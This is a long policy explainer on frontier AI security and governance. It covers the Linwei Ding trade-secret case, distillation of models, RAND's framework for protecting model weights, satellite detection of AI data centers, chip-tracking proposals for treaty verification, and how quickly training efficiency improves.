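The companies let some outsiders in. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four research organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements include a secure on-site workspace, cooling-off periods and rules about publication. These assessors can tell the public more about an unreleased model than satellite images can, but the company decides whom to admit, and each assessor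 is another person who could leak.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in May 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The Justice Department's indictment describes how he copied text from Google's files into a notes program on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs, which helped him avoid detection.

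A young Chinese company was recruiting Ding as its chief technology officer when the thefts began. In 2023 he founded his own company in Shanghai while still working for Google. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. That December, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer. The authorities arrested him in March 2024.

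According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), prosecutors said Ding took information about the hardware and software that let Google's data centers train large models, including chip blueprints. He did not take model weights. The information was closer to the plant layouts that Koval reportedly sent to Moscow than to a bomb design. To use it, Ding would have needed money, engineers and a chip manufacturer.

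In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On August 20 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions, ruling that the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. He upheld the theft convictions, each of which carries up to 10 years in prison. In the ruling, he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

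MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding was appealing by October. That month the State Department imposed sanctions on his company, on an investment firm that backs Chinese startups, and on three related entities.

About 22 months passed between Ding's first uploads and his arrest. Fuchs spied for years before investigators identified him in 1949. But Ding was careless and was openly raising money for a business based on what he took. A more disciplined thief might still be at work, so the comparison does not show that companies catch spies faster than the Army did.

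### Copying a model through its answers

Through distillation, a competitor can copy some of the abilities a company paid to create without stealing the model's weights or anything else from the company's computers. The competitor sends the model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers.

In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with its models. In February 2026 Anthropic made a more detailed accusation. It alleged that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The average was about 670 exchanges per account, few enough for many of the accounts to look like those of ordinary customers. The evidence comes from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own records, and both companies had commercial reasons to make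 the accusations.

In its prospectus, Anthropic attributed 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 to customers who broke its policies or terms of service. That was between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion of a total $33.24 billion. Fried reports that some outside experts think much of it came from distillation, which would mean that competitors paid Anthropic a large sum for the material they used to copy its models. The category also covers other violations, so the full amount is an upper limit on revenue from distillation.

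According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's new regional access policy was to take effect on November 12, 2026, and OpenAI was to start on November 20 to require approval for services that offer direct access to its models. Stricter rules can make distillation slower and more expensive, but the companies cannot stop customers from saving the models' answers.

### How well companies protect the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by Sella Nevo and colleagues for the research institute RAND, is the usual starting point for discussing weight theft. It identifies 38 ways to attack a company's weights, including exploiting software flaws, bribing employees and tampering with hardware. It also divides attackers into five levels, with rough limits on what each could spend on one operation.

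| Attacker | People and time | Budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amateur | One person for several days | Up to $1,000 |
| Professional looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people for several months | Up to $1 million |
| Leading state agency, ordinary operation | 100 people for a year | Up to $10 million |
| Leading state agency, top priority | 1,000 people, with years of preparation | Up to $1 billion |

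RAND's 2024 report "Securing AI Model Weights" describes a level of security that would probably stop each kind of attacker. It advises companies to keep copies of the weights on a small number of well-guarded systems, give fewer people access, and prepare for disloyal insiders. According to the report, stopping a state's top-priority operation would take years of work and help from governments.

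In May 2025 Anthropic announced stronger protection for its newest model, with more than 100 security controls. These included requiring two people to approve certain actions and limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held the model's weights. Anthropic aimed the controls at attackers such as criminal groups. It excluded sophisticated insiders and state programs that targeted it specifically, so it did not claim to meet RAND's two highest security levels.

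The Soviet Union, which had agents inside the Manhattan Project, would have been in RAND's highest category of attacker. A rival company may not need a spying operation like that, because it can try to hire the researchers. Meta reportedly offered one researcher as much as RAND assumes an attacker in that category would spend.

### Stolen weights and stolen bomb designs

Even with the bomb design from Fuchs, the Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build a reactor and extract the plutonium. Someone who stole a model's weights would not need equivalent facilities, because the model would already be trained.

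Running one copy of a model takes little equipment. The trillion-weight model in the earlier example would fit in the memory of eight of the Blackwell chips at Abilene. That campus cost $31.2 billion and holds about 400,000 chips, which is $78,000 per chip, including its share of everything else. At that rate, eight chips would cost about $620,000, and they would draw about 16 kilowatts. In this respect, stealing weights is closer to stealing finished plutonium than to stealing a design. Stolen weights would be harder to notice than stolen plutonium, though, because the company would still have its own copy.

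A single copy has limited use, however. A thief who wanted to serve millions of people, or run thousands of copies at once, would need many chips and the power to run them. A government that already had data centers could use a stolen model widely almost immediately, while a criminal group might be able to run only a few copies.

Stolen weights also lose value quickly. A 1945 bomb design would still work today, but a thief who copied GPT-4 in 2023 would now have a model weaker than some that anyone can download for free. The advantage would last longer if followers were slow to catch up, or if the stolen model had not yet been released.

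A model's weights also do not enable a thief to build the next model, because they do not include the training data, the code or the record of failed experiments. Reconstructing the methods from the weights would be very difficult, much as Soviet engineers could not have learned how to make a diffusion barrier from a captured bomb.

That limitation matters less if the thief already has good researchers. They could train the stolen model further or use its answers to train another model, without the limits that a company places on customers. They could also use it to write software and plan experiments, which a stolen bomb design could not do for Kurchatov's physicists.

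## Whether a large AI data center could be hidden

Satellites can photograph the large cooling units outside an AI campus, so Epoch AI thinks the AI buildout is much harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project was. But researchers have developed their methods on campuses that companies announce and file permits for. A government that wanted to hide a campus could make the researchers' work much harder.

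### Finding and measuring a campus

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, researchers usually start looking for a campus from a company announcement, a news story, a social media post or someone else's database. They rarely find one by searching images of a whole country. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked through images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They identified the buildings there by matching them to an Amazon data center in Indiana.

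From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse, except for the rows of cooling units and backup generators and the electrical substation beside it. In the United States, backup diesel generators normally need an air quality permit, and the application is a public record that gives their number and size, sometimes with blueprints and the owner's name. Grid operators and utilities announce large new customers, and companies sometimes disclose how many chips a building holds.

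Cooling equipment is a very useful clue to a site's power, as Epoch AI's Jean-Stanislas Denain explained in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type and the number and size of its fans. One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From these, Epoch AI estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, and by an industry rule of thumb every 3 gallons a minute carry away about 4.4 kilowatts of heat:

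144,480 ÷ 3 × 4.396 kW ≈ 212,000 kW, or 212 megawatts.

Few sites can be checked this closely. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. It expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

At Abilene, researchers can also start from the chips, a method that Epoch AI trusts more but can use less often. Each building holds about 50,000 Blackwell chips, rated at about 1.2 kilowatts each. By Epoch AI's ratios, the rest of the servers and the network equipment bring this to 1.74 times as much, and cooling and other losses add another 40 percent:

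50,000 × 1.2 kW × 1.74 × 1.4 ≈ 146,000 kW, or 146 megawatts per building.

Epoch AI compared six estimates of the Abilene data center's power, some based on chips or cooling equipment and some on direct reports. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. For all eight buildings, that gives about 1,180 megawatts, with a range of 1,110 to 1,520.

The largest errors come from misidentifying equipment. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1,500 megawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Charles Reeves avoided a similar mistake when interpreting the dots in the 1958 photograph of the Urals control room.

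Researchers also have to judge whether a finished building is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes how they did this at a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, in northern China. A satellite camera can record different colors at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan may leave colored fringes in the image. In March 2026, water vapor hung over some of the cooling towers at one building but not at another, which still had a crane above it. By May, fringes had appeared on the second building's fans and cars were parked outside. In August the campus was running about 170 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the campus's computing power at 7 percent of Colossus 2's.

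China controls its press, which did not prevent this estimate. But Huawei was not hiding the campus, and construction began after an official ceremony.

### Checking company claims against images

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* checked images of two sites against public statements and permits. Its author, a trained imagery analyst, had worked on Epoch AI's data, so the study is not an independent test of Epoch AI's methods.

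The company Khazna was building a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On October 15, 2024, it announced that work had begun, and a free satellite image from the day before confirmed this. On April 21, 2025, it announced that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". It had also promised to open the site by September 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the opening date for the first phase, which fits the images better.

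The study also includes an image of Ajman from May 2024, five months before the announcement. It shows some storage units and two fenced construction yards. Nobody could have told from the image that a data center was coming.

The other site was xAI's first Colossus data center, in Memphis. The local utility had published the location and capacity of two substations, and images showed a third about as large as the bigger of the two. The author inferred that the third could supply about 150 megawatts, which matched the utility's plans. Images also helped with checking permits. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a commissioned flight in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra ones. A satellite image from October showed 12, within the new permit's limit of 15.

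Power estimates from the Memphis cooling equipment were less precise. They ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, which includes the published figure of 300 but is too wide to confirm it.

The images could not show the chips or any cooling equipment inside the buildings. Clouds can hide a site for long periods, and a finished data center changes so little that parked cars may be the main sign of activity. An observer who watches from the start can learn more, because images taken before the roof goes on may show where the rows of computers will stand. The Federation of American Scientists also doubts that analysts could reliably find unknown data centers from images alone, as they would have to if a government kept one secret.

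### If a government tried to hide one

A government could hide some of the evidence by stopping the press from mentioning the site, leaving permits unpublished and ordering the utility to keep quiet. It could also build on military land, where outsiders expect unexplained construction, or at an industrial site that already has heavy power lines and cooling towers.

Cooling towers are one of the better clues to a small data center, but they would attract little attention at a big factory. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, calculate that a data center with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and fits into 2,000 square meters. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a building this small would look odd.

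A gigawatt campus would need about 100 times as much cooling. Abilene's eight buildings alone cover 89 acres, and few existing factories could add that much space without an obvious change. Censorship would not remove the campus from foreign satellite images. A government could release the heat into a lake, as Soviet planners did at Mayak, but the lake then showed a plume of hot water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), which considers more unusual hiding places, concludes that observers would be more likely to detect such a site during construction or maintenance than once it was finished.

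Epoch AI is therefore probably right that a rival government would notice a gigawatt campus. Much of the difference in secrecy between such a campus and the Manhattan Project comes from better observation. Oak Ridge and Hanford were also too big to hide from their neighbors, but Germany and Japan had no satellites. If they had been able to photograph Tennessee every week, they would have seen K-25 under construction.

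The purpose of a large AI data center would be harder to hide than Oak Ridge's was, at least from the people on the site. Oak Ridge's operators could run a calutron without knowing what it collected, but a technician who installs racks of AI chips can recognize them.

### Heat, power, chips and people

An observer would have other evidence besides photographs of buildings. Most of it resembles something that intelligence officers used against the Soviet atomic program.

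| Evidence | Atomic counterpart | Main weakness for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waste heat | Hot water in the lake at Mayak | Many industries release heat |
| Load on the grid | Power lines to Verkh-Neyvinsk | Other customers use power just as steadily, and a site can generate its own |
| Chip sales records | Calcium shipments from Bitterfeld | Smuggling and undisclosed production |
| Staff and whistleblowers | German scientists' letters and Soviet defectors | Few people know what the chips are calculating |

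Thermal satellites could help show which buildings are running. One that the company SatVu launched in March 2026 can distinguish features 3.5 meters across, which is enough to pick out warm roofs and cooling equipment. But AI produces no unique tracer like krypton-85, and heat does not show what the chips are calculating.

Electricity has the same limitation. Unlike an office building, a data center draws a lot of power day and night, but so does a smelter or a paper mill. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, the largest up to 500 megawatts. An extra 10 megawatts would not stand out among such customers. An extra gigawatt would need an explanation, though a government could offer a false one, such as a new aluminum plant.

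Chip records are more specific, because the most advanced AI chips have few other uses and few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, and three companies make the high-speed memory. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it could assign 1.12 million to China but not to a particular owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million, which they treat as an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. If these chips were as fast as H100s and one owner had them all, they would match Abilene's computing power.

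That limit depends on knowing how many chips exist. American analysts in the 1940s relied on an estimate of Soviet uranium that was too low, and analysts today could similarly undercount the chips of a government with its own chip factories. Exported chips can also reach unintended users. American rules require exporters to trace the final users of their chips, but C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) finds gaps in enforcement. Buyers do leave records, however. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of procurement documents that China's military published, and finds that the military is acquiring advanced American chips.

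People can reveal what this evidence doesn't show, including who uses a site and for what. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* names ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, only as the possible owner and user of the chips at a campus in Inner Mongolia with 221 megawatts of IT power. Insiders were much more precise about a site that the Chinese company DeepSeek was building in the same region. They said DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips there to answer users' questions and had no current plans to use them for training, according to a Bloomberg report cited by TechNode (2026).

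Many people could reveal a secret data center. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, lists AI researchers, data center operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors among the people involved in a data center. A secret project could employ fewer people than the atomic programs did, but each would be free to talk unless the government controlled their movements and mail, as the Soviet government did in its closed cities.

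### Smaller sites and training in several places

As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing power (90 percent confidence interval: 30 to 79 percent), up from about 15 percent a year earlier. The rest is not necessarily secret, since Epoch AI concentrates on large sites. It warns that many data centers under 100 megawatts could together provide significant computing power. Some data centers are also hard to measure even when researchers find them. A standard Amazon building, for example, has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

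The visible differences from ordinary buildings disappear as sites get smaller.

| Size in H100 chips | Approximate power | What stands outside | Time to repeat Grok 4's training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Large banks of cooling equipment | 5 months |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those at a hospital or hotel | 40 years |
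| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a shipping container | 400 years |

The times are based on 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and chips working at 40 percent of their top speed. By these estimates, a single site too small to recognize probably could not train a frontier model from scratch in a useful time. But better chips and training methods will shorten the times, and a small site could already run a stolen model.

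Several sites can also train one model together. Chips ordinarily combine their corrections to the model's weights after every training step, which requires very fast connections. In distributed training, each site can work on its own copy for many steps before the sites combine their changes, so they exchange much less data. Import AI (2025) reported that Google DeepMind had made one such method use connections 100 times more efficiently, and pointed out that much AI policy assumes watching large data centers is enough.

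Companies already connect distant campuses for reasons other than concealment. Microsoft designed its Fairwater campuses to train models together across hundreds of miles, according to Data Center Frontier, but the sites are enormous and easy to see. In late 2025, Epoch AI expected most training to stay at single sites for another two years. Individual campuses were growing fast enough, and connections between sites add ways for a training run to fail.

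Splitting a secret project across several sites would make each one less conspicuous but give observers more to find. Eight sites the size of one Abilene building would each draw over 100 megawatts, so satellites could still pick them out. A network of very small sites would be harder to see, but also much harder to run. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) argues that such a network would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one. MIRI is a research institute that wants an international halt to the most dangerous AI development.

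An invented example shows why the number matters. If a network has 20,000 sites, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposure, the chance that observers find at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)<sup>20,000</sup> ≈ 0.86, or 86 percent.

This assumes the risks are independent. Finding one site would also have limited use unless inspectors could connect it to the others. MIRI thinks they might be able to do this using traces on the network, even if the operator tried to disguise them.

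### Estimated odds and proposed agreements

Nobody has published a well-tested probability of detecting a hidden AI campus. The closest thing to a test is a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to classify satellite images. In a small sample, it recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on this result to conclude that sites with 10,000 H100s are still mostly detectable. They acknowledge that it is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The data centers in the sample were also not disguised. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out an actively hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they consider the upper end of that range difficult to conceal.

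AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario meant as a recommendation rather than a prediction, imagines the United States and China agreeing to delay superintelligent AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the project estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, most by finding large, visible data centers and the rest through customer records. The project also considers the possibility that China cheats by starting to divert chips a year before the agreement.

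Even the missing 1.5 percent could matter, because it would be about 300,000 of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count. If these chips were as fast as H100s and worked together, they could repeat Grok 4's training in about seven weeks. But each of the largest companies of 2026 has access to several times as many.

Most proposals for verifying an AI agreement therefore combine outside observation with access to the sites. Governments would register existing chips, track new ones from the factory and send inspectors to data centers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also proposes using records from suppliers of other specialized data center equipment and checking known buildings for hidden rooms full of chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, judges that governments could verify rules on data centers within a few years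 if they made a serious effort. They would have to install special monitoring hardware, because nobody can tell from outside whether a permitted data center is running a forbidden calculation.

The smaller the clusters a treaty covers, the less an observer could check without access to the sites. MIRI's researchers proposed a treaty that would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A cluster of that size draws about as much electricity as a dozen American homes, so satellites would be useless for finding it.

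The nuclear test-ban talks of the early 1960s faced a similar problem. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections to allow. War on the Rocks describes their positions as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government would accept. The treaty they signed in 1963 banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not the underground tests that would have required inspectors.

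## Whether AI development resembles uranium enrichment or ordinary software

Proposals to limit AI by registering chips and inspecting data centers borrow from controls on enriched uranium. They make sense if training a powerful model will keep requiring a large amount of equipment that inspectors can count. If better methods soon let people train such a model on a few machines, governments will find AI about as hard to limit as any other software.

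AI development resembles uranium enrichment fairly closely for a company trying to reach the frontier, less so for a company willing to stay a year or two behind, and hardly at all for someone who only wants to run a finished model.

### The case for counting chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) compares AI development with uranium enrichment in detail. Mines and mills produce uranium concentrate, and enrichment plants turn it into reactor fuel or weapons material. Similarly, factories produce chips, and developers use them to train models that may be harmless or dangerous. Both processes are long and expensive, which gives governments a chance to monitor them.

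Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to regulate than data, algorithms or researchers. Large clusters of chips are detectable because they need so much power and cooling. The owner of a chip can stop other people from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published method. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed. Few companies can make the chips, and even TSMC relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. By comparison, each type of dual-use equipment that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

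Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check what chips have been calculating, which cannot be learned by counting them. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. Developers would keep records of their training runs, which inspectors could compare with the snapshots. Inspectors would also monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody could build up a large secret stock. The rules would not apply to consumer devices.

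In *The Closing Window* (2026), Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, makes a more recent case for such a system. Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, and that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers. Governments could ban training runs above a set amount of compute and move all but the smallest clusters into monitored data centers. Barnett wants governments to keep the ability to stop AI development, but does not ask them to stop it now.

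The cost of frontier AI supports the comparison with uranium enrichment, because few organizations could spend so much and fewer could do it secretly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. A gigawatt data center takes about two years to build. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

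Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is inexact. A chip corresponds to a centrifuge, not to uranium, because it processes the material, which is data. Chips also aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect at a border than uranium.

### The case for treating AI as software

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, compare AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that governments would struggle to restrict AI to a few organizations, and that trying would make society more fragile.

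AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* focuses on chips. It describes nuclear controls as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. Smugglers already move large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China, and Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own. Many users may not need the best chips if slightly older open models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes.

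Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that few organizations have enough compute to build a frontier model, but they worry more about what happens after one is built, because nobody can stop a model from spreading once its developer releases it openly. They also point out that governments have no monopoly on AI. In 2023 companies built 51 notable models and governments built two. Klyman and Piliero would therefore limit what countries do with AI. As a precedent, they cite a 2015 pledge by the American and Chinese presidents not to steal intellectual property through hacking.

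In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method. Sastry and colleagues cite this case as a reason to control chips rather than algorithms.

Defenders of chip controls can answer some of these objections. Barnett agrees that smuggling is a serious problem, but thinks governments could track new chips much more easily than those already sold. The most valuable controls would then be on the machines that make chips. AI Frontiers accepts that export controls can delay a country's competitors, and Sastry and colleagues write that limits on compute may delay the spread of a capability rather than prevent it. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much time controls would gain and whether that would justify the drawbacks.

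Barnett also makes a large concession to the view that AI resembles ordinary software. To restrain AI for more than a few months, governments would probably have to restrict research as well as chips, because better methods would let developers do more with small clusters. Barnett hopes that a secret research program would be noticeable because few people can advance the frontier, but this would no longer help if AI systems could do the research themselves.

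### Comparing uranium and AI

| Property | Weapons-grade uranium | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scarce input | Enrichment plants, which few countries have | Advanced chips, which few companies can make |
| Output per unit of power | Nearly constant for a given method | Improves several-fold a year |
| Copying the product | Every kilogram takes the same work | Copying the weights costs almost nothing |
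| Civilian use | Power reactors, mostly with much less enriched uranium | The same model can do civilian and military work |
| Fixed threshold of danger | About 25 kilograms | None agreed |
| Proof by test | An explosion that other countries can detect | Private tests whose results depend on the questions |

AI development most resembles uranium enrichment in its need for a scarce input, AI chips, but even this similarity is imperfect. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Inspectors would have to track a rapidly growing stock, and the same percentage of missing chips would represent more computing power every year.

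The line between civilian and military nuclear technology is less sharp than Klyman and Piliero argue. Their reasoning is that power reactors do not need bomb-grade uranium or plutonium extracted from used fuel. But France extracts plutonium from used civilian fuel, and enriching uranium for a reactor takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Still, an inspector can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, and nobody has a similar measurement that separates peaceful AI models from harmful ones. Klyman and Piliero give the example of a system that helps scientists make new drugs and could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

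A bomb also needs a certain amount of fissile material, so inspectors can check whether a country could have diverted that much. Designers can reduce the amount, but not by a factor of a thousand.

AI capability has no agreed danger threshold. AI Frontiers argues that even a single crude bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. Superintelligence might be an exception if the first country to build it gained a lasting advantage. Regulators have used training compute as a substitute threshold. A 2023 US executive order, for instance, used 10<sup>26</sup> operations. But training compute is an input and doesn't measure what a model can do.

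Barnett admits that nobody knows where the dangerous point is or can predict before training what a model will be able to do, and therefore wants governments to act early. Critics of fixed limits can use the same uncertainty to argue that any particular number is arbitrary. The uncertainty is a good reason to prepare controls, but it doesn't help a regulator choose a limit.

Tests also prove less about AI models than about bombs. A nuclear explosion proves to other countries, as well as to the one that built the bomb, that it works, as the Soviet test did in 1949. AI companies can test a model without outsiders noticing, and different tests can give very different impressions of it. In November 2026, Epoch AI published results from trying six models on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models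 on its general index of AI capability.

### How fast training becomes more efficient

The value of a limit on compute depends heavily on how quickly developers learn to train the same capability with less compute. Researchers usually estimate this rate by comparing models that reached similar scores at different times. They have little data because companies often don't publish how much compute they used.

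*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate that training efficiency improves about threefold a year. At that rate, a training run that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. The central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) is sixfold, but its estimates range from no improvement to 50-fold depending on the method.

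Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a higher best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks only at models that reached a given score with less compute than any earlier model. It finds a median of about 16-fold a year and a weighted average of about 60-fold, using weights that the author chose subjectively.

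Suppose that a model needs 1,000 megawatts for 100 days today. If developers keep using the same chips for the same number of days, and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the power needed after t years is

P = 1,000 MW ÷ g<sup>t</sup>.

| Yearly improvement | Today | After one year | After two years | After three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2-fold | 1,000 MW | 500 MW | 250 MW | 125 MW |
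| 3-fold | 1,000 MW | 333 MW | 111 MW | 37 MW |
| 10-fold | 1,000 MW | 100 MW | 10 MW | 1 MW |
| 50-fold | 1,000 MW | 20 MW | 0.4 MW | 0.008 MW |

With a tenfold improvement each year, a model that now needs a campus almost as large as Abilene would need less than one Abilene building after a year, and a site with cooling equipment like a hospital's after three. With a threefold improvement each year, it would still need 37 megawatts after three years, enough to require large, conspicuous cooling equipment. The bottom row is hard to believe over three years because it implies a 125,000-fold improvement.

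Switching from diffusion to centrifuges cut the power needed by a 1,000-megawatt enrichment plant about 50-fold, to 20 megawatts, in a single step. AI training would match that improvement in about 20 months if it improved tenfold a year, or in about three and a half years if it improved threefold, and would keep improving if the trend continued.

Centrifuges made separative work cheaper, but a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium still took about 193 units of it. More efficient chips are the closest AI equivalent, because they do the same number of operations with less electricity. Better training methods reduce the number of operations, but no enrichment method can reduce the 193 units without leaving more uranium-235 in the waste. American analysts missed the Soviet centrifuges, and a better training method would be even harder to detect because it may need no new equipment.

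A fixed limit on compute would become outdated at the same speed. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes 100,000 H100 chips about a month at 40 percent of their top speed. After three years of tenfold annual improvements, developers could train an equally capable model with 10<sup>23</sup> operations, which would take 100 chips about a month. Sastry and colleagues recommend that regulators review their limits at least once a year. A regulator could keep lowering the limit, but the limit would then cover more and more universities and small companies.

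### Why small developers may gain less

These calculations assume that efficiency improves equally for large and small training runs, which may be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that two changes could account for most of the improvement between 2017 and 2023. Developers replaced an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, and found a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help large training runs more than small ones.

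Epoch AI reports that in the paper's experiments, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM in a run of 10<sup>15</sup> operations, but 26 times less in a run of 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Part of the measured progress may therefore have come from making training runs larger. If so, limiting the size of training runs would also slow efficiency gains, and critics would be overestimating how quickly such limits become useless.

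This evidence is limited because the experiments stopped at about 10<sup>18</sup> operations. The researchers had to extrapolate to runs 100,000 times larger, and frontier runs are even larger than that.

Better data is another likely source of progress, and some of it comes from distilling existing models. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with about 3 percent of the training compute. However, someone must train the original model first.

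### The price of an answer

Training efficiency is easy to confuse with a much-quoted estimate that AI is getting 13 times cheaper each year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the price of running a model to reach a given benchmark score. They found that it fell by about 47 percent a quarter, which over four quarters gives

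1 ÷ 0.53<sup>4</sup> ≈ 12.7.

In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for four hundredths of a cent a question.

The price of an answer can fall without any improvement in training, because chips get cheaper or competition forces companies to accept smaller profits. A company can also spend extra compute on training a small model well. The small model costs less to run, so the price falls even though the training run is larger.

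Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to remove some of these effects by looking only at open models, to reduce the influence of competition, and adjusting for the falling price of hardware. That left an improvement of about threefold a year, according to a summary in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Roodman and Bye also found that the price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, by about 75-fold a year, and that the rate drops to 4.7-fold two years later. Using 13-fold in the gigawatt example would therefore be a mistake, even though it is close to Epoch AI's guess for training.

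### The three-month lag of open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download its weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long ago the best public closed model had reached the best open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

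Kimi's lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4. This method adds a day to the lag every day until a better open model appears. Raschka's earlier examples range from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 to 130 days for DeepSeek-R1.

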